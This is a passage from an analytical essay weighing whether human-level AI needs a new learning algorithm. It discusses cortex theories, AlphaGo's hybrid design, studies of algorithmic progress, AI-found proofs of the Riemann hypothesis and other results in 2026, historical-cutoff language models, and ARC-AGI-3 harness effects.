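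However, his lobster example supports his argument less than he wants. A programmer can replace the lobster's circuit because she already knows exactly what it should produce, and people didn't need to study lobsters to learn how to make a rhythm. Byrnes describes the cortex as a machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses the model to choose actions that bring rewards. EfficientZero fits that description but is far from human-level AI. If the cortex has a special algorithm, it must be in how the cortex does these things, which the description omits. Researchers would have to find it among the biological details without knowing which of them matter.

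Byrnes also predicts that once somebody understands the outline of the cortex's algorithm, existing papers will fill in most of the rest. The dopamine recordings are only a partial precedent for this. They had been made before theorists recognised TD learning in them, but engineers already had the whole algorithm, so nobody needed the recordings to fill in the rest.

His essay also quotes a less encouraging case from a book by Matthew Cobb. For more than fifty years, neuroscientists have argued over two models of a simple circuit in the eye, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. A 2017 wiring map of the fly's motion detector, which included the signs of the connections, did not settle the argument. Byrnes could fairly reply that an engineer can use whichever model works. Nobody can test his prediction until someone has the outline, and the prediction includes no date for that.

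### How fast is the field moving?

*The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) revisits ten-year forecasts from a collection of essays that leading neuroscientists published in 2014. The Allen Institute in Seattle planned to catalogue the brain's cell types, connections and responses, and did so. The Human Brain Project, a European effort costing about a billion euros, set out to simulate the brain but made only modest advances. Mineault blames poor governance, inflated promises, and the decision to simulate details that nobody had measured and that the project never planned to measure.

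Discovering an algorithm is much harder to schedule than building an atlas. The Allen Institute could plan and budget for a catalogue of cell types because everyone knew in 2014 what a finished one would look like. Nobody can describe a finished theory of the cortex. The Transmitter's *Future watch* suggests that we could learn how the brain's parts work together in "the next decade or two", but that is a hope without a plan. Mineault's review gives some reason to trust neuroscientists' plans for collecting data, but little reason to trust a predicted date for the theory.

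Measurement has sped up. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Kording estimated that the number of neurons recorded at once was doubling about every seven years. In *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026), Zanichelli and colleagues use a measure that also accounts for how often each neuron is sampled, and find that it has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. Going from a million mouse neurons to all 70 million would take six more doublings, or about 15 years at the faster rate and more than 40 at the slower one. Physical limits may slow the growth before then, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

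Mapping the brain's wiring faces fewer physical limits, because a preserved brain can be imaged slowly. In 2023 Byrnes thought it reasonable to hope for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s if all went well, but by late 2025 the current projects were aiming to map only 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

AI is already making this work cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest tracing methods have cut important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more, so people have far less to correct. But AI cannot change how fast a mouse learns or how much light passes through its brain.

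It might help more with interpretation. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes teams at Meta, Stanford and elsewhere that train large networks to predict brain activity as LLMs predict text. In November, Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton debated whether a model that predicts the brain also explains it. Jain and Lichtman would count successful prediction and simulation as a form of understanding. That may be enough for medicine, but a network that predicts an adult brain's activity has captured what the brain learned, though not necessarily the rule it used to learn. To reveal the rule, a model would have to predict how the brain changes over weeks of learning, and someone would then have to work out how the model makes those predictions.

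An AI able to do that could probably also invent learning rules and test them directly on artificial networks, where many experiments take only hours. So as AI gets better at research, any missing algorithm becomes less likely to be discovered first by studying the brain.

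## Can known methods, combined, be enough?

Hardly anyone expects pretraining alone to produce human-level AI. People who doubt that an algorithm is missing mostly put their hopes in hybrids, systems that combine known methods. They argue that for every weakness of one known method, another known method can make up for it. They also argue that engineers can join these methods in one system, and that any remaining weaknesses will shrink as the system gets more computation and practice. If they are right, human-level AI needs engineering and scale, but no unknown principle.

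The argument holds even if the combined system is ugly and expensive. But it fails if all the known methods share a weakness. For instance, if none of them can form a truly new concept, combining them may not help. The argument also fails in practice if there are too many weaknesses for engineers to fix.

### How AlphaGo worked

The best-known successful hybrid is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are around $10^{360}$ ways to play, far too many for any computer to examine. David Silver and colleagues had described an earlier version in *Nature* that January.

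To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a convolutional network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. A network like this learns good habits, but it also copies human mistakes, and it falls into traps because it never looks ahead.

To get beyond imitation, Silver and colleagues had the network play against earlier versions of itself, and used reinforcement learning to make the moves from won games more likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Self-play also helped a second network, which estimated who was winning, generalise to new positions. When trained on human games, it memorised them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and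 the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

During a game, the program also searched. It tried out thousands of continuations, and at each position it explored the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result so far of continuations that begin with the move, $P(a)$ is the probability that the first network gives it, $n(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries across all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks as the search tries them. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has a probability of 50%, 90 tries and an average result of 0.50, so it scores 0.555. Move B has a probability of 5%, but its 10 tries have averaged 0.56, so it scores 0.605 and the search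 tries B next. Search can therefore lead the program to a move that the network rated unlikely. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee astonished the commentators, and the program estimated that a human would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times.

DeepMind measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. With search, its rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The network alone rated 3,055, which implies odds of about 200,000 to one against it beating the full system. Search also improved the network, which learned to predict the moves that search had chosen, and the improved network then made the next search better.

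None of AlphaGo's methods was new. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, self-play in backgammon from about 1992 and its style of search from 2006. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that known methods can do far more together than separately. However, most human work lacks Go's exact rules, which let a program look ahead without error, and its clear winner at the end of every game.

### A language model in place of the Go network

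Current agents combine methods in a similar way. To prove a theorem, for example, an agent might use a language model that its developers have already trained on similar tasks by reinforcement learning. The model splits the theorem into smaller statements and uses a search tool to find potentially useful published results. It then writes a proof of the first statement in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean either accepts the proof or returns an error message, which the model reads before trying again. The agent saves each proved statement in a file so that a fresh copy of the model can continue when the first copy's input is full.

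| Part | What it contributes | Its weakness | What makes up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Broad knowledge and plausible ideas | Confident mistakes | The proof checker |
| Proof checker | Certainty about each step | No ideas of its own | The language model |
| Reinforcement learning | Skill beyond imitation | Needs some early successes | Pretraining |
| Saved notes | Results that outlast one input | Leave the weights unchanged | Further training |

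In his dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski described the first weakness. When he asked LLMs to prove new theorems, the proofs looked plausible but usually assumed what they were meant to prove. Newer models made the same kind of error in places that were harder to spot, though Lean catches such errors every time.

A checker also makes an unreliable model far more useful. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the model gets each one right only 2% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is practically zero. If Lean checks every attempt and the model can try each step up to 500 times, the chance of failing at any given step is $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004, and the whole proof succeeds more than 99% of the time.

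This calculation assumes the attempts are independent and the model has some chance of finding every step. If one step needs an idea the model would never produce, the chance of success is zero however many attempts it makes. Byrnes expects this wherever a problem requires a new concept. Memory is the other weak point, because saved notes have so far been a poor substitute for updating the model's weights.

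### Does the list of faults ever end?

A listener named Mateusz raised a more general objection when Demski and Benson-Tilsen debated in public. He compared their exchange to arguments about AI safety in which an optimist suggests a remedy for each new danger a pessimist names. At some point the optimist should expect dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Demski kept suggesting remedies for the faults of LLMs, so by the same logic he should expect further faults that nobody has described. Mateusz concluded that anyone who expects superintelligence soon needs a systematic understanding of intelligence.

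Demski answered that the comparison doesn't hold because capability researchers can fail and try again, while in safety the first problem that people miss may kill them. If a new kind of LLM disappoints, its makers fix it and release another. He added that they only need to improve the abilities that matter for AI research until AI can take over the search for the remaining faults.

He also pointed out that laboratories had already changed how they train models twice in a few years. A model that only imitates text is limited by what people can write. In 2022 companies began to train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reasoning models followed in 2024, and human judgement no longer limits them on tasks that a program can mark.

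Researchers' freedom to retry is a good reason to expect that they will eventually build human-level AI. It is a weaker reason to think known methods will be enough, because a retry might succeed by finding a new principle. The same is true of Demski's second reply, since the AI that takes over the search might discover a missing algorithm.

Benson-Tilsen thought that more rounds of repair would produce systems that do more tasks without becoming more creative. In his view, a strong mind needs several algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very rich search, and there is no reason to expect a system to contain them by luck, "like how piles of steel aren't randomly bridges." He also argued that when an LLM performs an impressive task, people should conclude partly that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Demski roughly agreed. The argument is fair for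 conversation, which LLMs managed sooner and with less understanding than many people expected. But someone could say the same about every future achievement, so the argument is weak unless they specify beforehand which tasks do need general intelligence.

### What past progress consisted of

If the hybrid argument is right, we might expect past progress to have come from a long series of modest improvements. Researchers measure such improvements by how much computation they save. A new method that reaches the same error as an old one with one-tenth of the computation is a tenfold gain. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

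Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They ran ablations, replacing single components of a small modern transformer with older versions to measure what each contributed. These components included the function applied to each neuron's sum, the way the network represents word order, the step that keeps its numbers in a steady range, and the rule that turns calculated errors into weight changes. None of the modern versions improved efficiency by as much as a factor of two, and several made almost no difference.

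Gundlach and colleagues also measured the effect of all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network that reads text one word at a time. The total gain was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlapped. This matters for the hybrid argument because methods that remedy the same weakness add less together than their separate merits would suggest. Even with generous estimates for better data and other things they did not test, they reached only 76-fold, still short by a factor of 290.

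Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that matter more as models grow. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million weights and found that error fell faster for the transformers as computation increased. Suppose that, after subtracting the error no model can avoid, an LSTM trained with computation $C$ has error $aC^{-\alpha}$ and a transformer has error $bC^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. The transformer's gain $f$ is the factor by which it can reduce its computation and still match the LSTM:

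$$aC^{-\alpha} = b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The gain therefore depends on the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year when computation grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies an exponent on $C$ of about 0.35, so ten times as much computation makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large. By contrast, a modern transformer and one with its older components restored improved at nearly the same rate.

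They divide the gain as follows, at the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Source | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second row reflects the correction of a mistake about how to use extra computation. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using it mainly for larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that the amount of text should grow in proportion to the number of weights. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

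An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute, warns that the paper extrapolates "heroically". The paper's largest LSTM run used less than $10^{17}$ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the computation to which the table applies. The essay argues that better data also explain a good deal, especially data written by stronger models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues count this gain as a constant factor of two, but two other studies put it at 7 and 20. Correcting it would make the many small improvements matter even less.

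Byrnes draws heavily on this work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He concludes that the transformer was a very important idea and that all later improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably saved less than a factor of ten in computation since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the progress to better handling of longer inputs, adjustments for particular hardware, better data, and new kinds of training and tools whose value can't be expressed as a saving in computation.

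As a rough check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and hardware-specific adjustments for 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them partly to fit, and he says he is no expert on the subject.

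This history offers evidence for both sides. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, as it did in 2017 with the transformer. If so, small refinements may not be enough to reach human-level AI. But the transformer, the largest advance in the period, combined known parts and was trained by backpropagation, so it did not need a new learning algorithm. The studies also measure the compute needed to predict text, and a model can gain important abilities without getting better at that. The 22,000-fold estimate barely reflects reinforcement learning, tools and proof checkers, which account for most of the change from text predictor to agent.

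### The Riemann hypothesis

In autumn 2026 such agents solved problems that many experts had expected to need new ideas. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A smooth formula, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, predicts how many primes there are up to $x$. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error of that prediction:

$$\big|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)\big| \le K\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

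where $\pi(x)$ is the true number of primes and $K$ is a constant. Up to a million, for example, there are 78,498 primes and the formula gives about 78,627.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein ran the whole proof through Lean again and then through a second checker, written independently by other programmers, and neither found an error.

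The result surprised almost everyone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters a week earlier still expected a solution in about 2035. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the mathematician Terence Tao said in October that the problem needed something beyond current AI. Tao had said earlier, Zador adds, that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before.

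Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggests a new connection. He calls the proof a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree $D$ that has every solution as a root, repeated $m$ times. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, counting repeats, so the equation has at most $D/m$ solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each root is repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

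Making a polynomial vanish repeatedly at a point requires controlling its derivatives, but ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts. Alpöge thought this detail alone would astonish other mathematicians. He says he chose the ideas to combine and the setting in which to try them, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

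Zador reports that the proof seems to rely entirely on existing kinds of mathematics, though mathematicians are still studying it. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that a program generated his analysis of the proof. He compares Claude's approach to the massive search of Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov at chess. AlphaGo seems a closer comparison, because a proof has unlimited possible steps and a search without good learned judgement would fail. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, likewise suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move.

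It is too early to say how original the proof is, because nobody understands all of it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A written version would fill about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage at first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a vast library and takes it off the shelf. He later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

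De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof must give people understanding. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't affect whether an AI can settle questions that people could not. It does matter for the argument about concepts, because new concepts often emerge when mathematicians rework a clumsy first proof. Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, calls this giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI already helps with this work. Rubinstein wrote his unfinished 265-page guide to the proof with Claude and two other AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

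### Two results that contradicted expectations

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is harder to attribute to human creativity than the Riemann proof, whose creative part a sceptic could credit to Alpöge. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods had reduced the exponent to a smaller multiple of $n$, and the hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better.

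OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

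In November OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools takes about $n^3$ operations to multiply two $n$ by $n$ tables of numbers, and decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the minimum to be 2, but OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026).

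These results contradicted what most experts had written, so a model could not have reached them by repeating its training data. They refute the claim that such systems can only reproduce known answers, and Benson-Tilsen can no longer cite poor performance on novel mathematics as evidence that LLMs lack something. Byrnes's narrower claim survives, because the models were trained on number theory and computer science, and nobody has yet shown that any of the proofs depends on a concept as new to the model as eigenvectors would be to someone who had never heard of a matrix. But his claim now matters less in practice, because if recombining known concepts is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, fewer human jobs than one might have supposed require more than that.

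### Work that no program can check

All these successes came on problems where a program can check whether an answer is correct. A checker, such as Lean for mathematical proofs, lets a model fail thousands of times with little consequence, and it also provides rewards for reinforcement learning. Nobody has a similar program for judging whether a business plan is sound, whether a definition will still be useful in ten years, or whether a theorem is worth proving.

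The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, Demski's second reply is much stronger, because AI could take over the search for whatever current systems lack.

However, testing an idea in AI research costs far more than checking a proof. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement may look modest in a small experiment and show its value only in a large one. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold in their smallest comparison and several hundredfold when extrapolated to 2023. Forethought is more hopeful, arguing that such improvements become easier to notice as experiments get larger, and that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today. AI researchers can therefore check their ideas,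 but the tests are slow and expensive, and the results are clearest only at large scale.

### Unpublished methods

Outsiders also can't confirm that known methods alone produced the results of autumn 2026, because laboratories do not publish how they train their strongest models. Persiflage could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from his skill and how much from access to better models and more computation. Outsiders would be just as unable to detect a new learning algorithm inside Anthropic or OpenAI. If there is one, the results are evidence that something was missing and that engineers have found at least part of it.

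Claims from inside the laboratories do not settle the matter. Byrnes quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better methods were worth about a factor of four a year. Amodei said that companies regularly find small improvements and occasionally one worth a factor of ten. Byrnes suspects that the fourfold estimate counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its use of their capacity falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers work to restore it to 60%. They might call that a 1.5-fold improvement in method, but an outsider would see only more chips. Still, Amodei knows what Anthropic does, and Byrnes says he has never trained an LLM.

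The best public evidence on whether there is a secret algorithm is now old. OpenAI did not reveal how it trained o1, but DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months and published its method, which was ordinary reinforcement learning. So o1 probably did not depend on any important secret. Nobody outside the laboratories has yet matched the models that produced the proofs of late 2026 and published how they did it.

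## How can the claim be tested?

Secrecy and vague claims both make it harder to test whether an algorithm is missing. As usually stated, "something is missing" and "known methods suffice" are each consistent with most of what could happen in the next few years.

Someone who thinks an algorithm is missing can always point to something AI cannot do yet. Chess was once an example, and then Go, conversation and original mathematics. Someone who thinks known methods suffice can blame any failure on too little computation or unfinished engineering, and can call any discovery a variation on something familiar. Suppose that in 2028 a company releases a transformer that keeps learning while people use it, using a rule nobody has tried before. Byrnes could call the rule the missing algorithm, while his opponents could call the system a hybrid because everything else in it is old.

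It helps to set a cut-off date for which methods count as known, such as the end of 2026. It seems better to count a method only if researchers had already made it work in an AI system by then, not merely published it. Linnainmaa published the mathematics of backpropagation in 1970, sixteen years before it became famous as a way to train neural networks. Anyone who said in 1975 that published methods could train a deep network would have been right, but that would not have brought them any closer to training one.

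Even with clear definitions, the claim that human-level AI needs an undiscovered algorithm is easier to refute than the claim that known methods are enough. One human-level system built from known methods would refute the first claim, but no number of failures could refute the second, because the next attempt might succeed. A failure counts as evidence only if people who believe in known methods have said beforehand how soon success should come and how much computation it should take.

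### When LLMs did not plateau

Byrnes restated his claim in early 2026, in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He used to say that LLMs would plateau. He now thinks "plateau" was the wrong word, because it implies that they stop improving on every axis. He pointed out that chess engines haven't plateaued, since they keep getting better at chess. He said he should have claimed that there are axes on which LLMs will never be as powerful as a human brain. He also conceded that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what LLMs can now do.

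A predicted plateau is easy to test by plotting scores against time and checking whether the line flattens. The new version is much harder to refute because it doesn't specify the axes, "never" has no deadline, and any lasting weakness, however minor, would make it true.

But in the same interview, Byrnes also said that the human abilities he has in mind are starting companies and inventing science and technology from scratch. He expects LLMs to struggle more the further they get from anything on the internet, in books or in data that companies have commissioned. These details, along with his examples of the linear algebra textbook and the billion-dollar company, make the claim testable, though mostly in one direction. An LLM that did these things would refute the claim, but a failure in 2027 would do little to support it, because almost everyone expects LLMs to fail at them that soon.

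Shapira objected that LLMs can now program almost anything, so a task's novelty is no longer much of an obstacle. Byrnes answered that nearly any program resembles something in the training data. A fair test must therefore establish that a task is new before the AI attempts it.

### A model that stops in 1911

The surest way to make an idea new to a model is to leave it out of the training data. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training an LLM only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the proposal and the first attempts at something like it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes testing AI on rediscovering known breakthroughs.

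If known methods suffice, a large enough model should be able to find Einstein's theory, or at least take some of the main steps. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts that it won't. He distinguishes deduction, which works out what follows from given assumptions, from induction, which generalises from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. He concedes that an LLM given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the consequences. But he calls LLMs "structurally incapable" of arriving at those assumptions, because Einstein had too few observations to reach them by induction. An examiner could therefore run the test both with and without the assumptions supplied. Zahavy expects a strong model to pass only when they are supplied.

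Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to 张, he described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, hoping it would come up with quantum mechanics and relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Mostly it produced plausible period language without understanding the physics. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model failed even with that help, probably because it was generally weak, so its failure provides little evidence about abduction.

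Even the remark about pulses may have come indirectly from modern LLMs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900, which appears to be the model behind Hla's project, learned to follow instructions from answers that modern LLMs had written freely. Those LLMs were trained on text about photons, and the wording of their answers could have contained hints of it.

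Luo and colleagues worked hard to prevent such leaks. They trained a model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, after deleting library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. To teach it to answer questions, they used only replies built from the words of old documents. The model still picked up information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to later volumes of publications that had started before 1913. The library had catalogued those volumes under the starting date.

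The table gives Luo and colleagues' measurements for three historical models and a modern one. Before instruction training, they tested the models on ARC-Easy, the set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. After instruction training, they tested the models' knowledge of events. A correct answer about an event before the cut-off had to include the year, and any real knowledge of a later event counted as a leak.

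| Model | Cut-off | Weights | ARC-Easy | Earlier events recalled | Later events leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | not tested | not tested |

The leaks look small, but that may be because the historical models retain little of their training text, including what they were meant to learn. A stronger model would probably retain more of the leaked text, and a single page about relativity could invalidate the test.

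These models are also far too weak for a failure to mean much. TypewriterLM gets more than half of the school science questions wrong, so nobody should expect it to discover general relativity. It had about 230 times less training text than Motif 3, and only 0.13% of that text came from the collection of Royal Society papers. The text was all in English, whereas Einstein wrote in German. The amount of text from before 1911 is fixed, so researchers can't keep collecting more. They would need to make models learn more from the same text, perhaps with the repeated training and averaging that worked on small data sets.

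The general relativity test is also very hard. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, so an AI could fail it and still be human-level. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest a wider range of targets for their model, including a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 photocopying patent. Testing an AI on a long list of discoveries, from easy to very hard, would allow partial scores and a comparison with ordinary inventors.

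There are easier but less secure ways to withhold knowledge. One is to tell a modern model to ignore everything after 1911, but *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that such instructions fail because LLMs cannot reliably tell which period their knowledge comes from. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, though a model might still recognise a famous idea. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how later text can also give away an answer without containing the question. For example, a model trained on text that treats Mercury's orbit as a famous anomaly has a clue to where Newton's theory might be flawed.

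Invented worlds avoid the problem altogether. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model learned something about the systems but arrived at a different wrong law of gravity for each one. This supports the view that learning to predict is not the same as finding the underlying rule. But the model specialised in orbits, and an LLM agent that could write down equations and check them against the data might do much better.

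### Taking out linear algebra

Byrnes's linear algebra experiment has an advantage over the Einstein test because it withholds only one subject. The model can learn from trillions of words about everything else, so it could be strong enough for a failure to be informative. The filtering is hard because linear algebra turns up throughout physics, statistics, computer graphics and AI research. A filter that removes too little will leave the subject in the training data, and one that removes too much will make the model bad at mathematics in general.

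A good version would compare four models on hard questions that the textbooks don't answer directly.

| Training data | Extra help | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | None | The best score to expect |
| Everything except linear algebra | None | Whether the filter worked |
| Everything except linear algebra | Textbooks in the input, and unlimited written reasoning | Whether a model with fixed weights can learn the subject |
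| Everything except linear algebra | Further training on the textbooks and on exercises the model sets itself | Whether a known learning algorithm can teach it |

Byrnes predicts that a model with the textbooks in its input will do hardly better on these questions than one without them. His critics could predict that the textbooks will close much of the gap to the model trained on everything, and that they will close more of it for larger models. If the textbooks help only when the model trains on them, Byrnes is right about fixed weights, but backpropagation is enough to fix the problem. The result that would most support a missing algorithm is that further training fails too, even though students learn the subject from the same books in a few months.

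Nobody seems to have published this experiment, probably because it requires training at least two large models from scratch. Levine and colleagues have started a similar one, testing whether a model trained only on text from before 1931 can learn to write computer programs from examples. Programming is a good choice because books that old contain almost nothing about it. But their model has the same weakness as the other historical ones, so we would learn more from its success than from its failure.

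### Unfamiliar games

Inventing something new for an AI to learn is easier than hiding existing knowledge from it. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC puzzles, did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the number people need, so it measures how much experience the player requires as well as whether it succeeds.

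If models cannot learn properly while in use, they should need many more actions than people do. ARC Prize expected this even in games that the models eventually solved. Early scores seemed to support it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

OpenAI then found that much of the trouble came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and in long games it also dropped the oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and replacing the dropped moves with a summary raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote a sixth as much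 text.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on non-public games. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes | Harness that preserves its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
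| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same weights, so a new learning algorithm cannot explain the difference in scores. In the standard harness, the model had no record of its own thinking, and ordinary engineering supplied one. Extra reasoning effort made little difference with the record but mostly helped without it, presumably because the model could reconstruct more of what it had lost. Someone who saw only the standard scores might have attributed a fault in the surrounding software to the model.

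The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. That criticism is fair if the question is how Astra compares with other companies' models under identical conditions, or whether it can choose good notes for itself, but it isn't a good reason to doubt that known methods suffice, because someone who believes in hybrids expects memory to come from outside the weights. The lower score wasn't poor by human standards either, since OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

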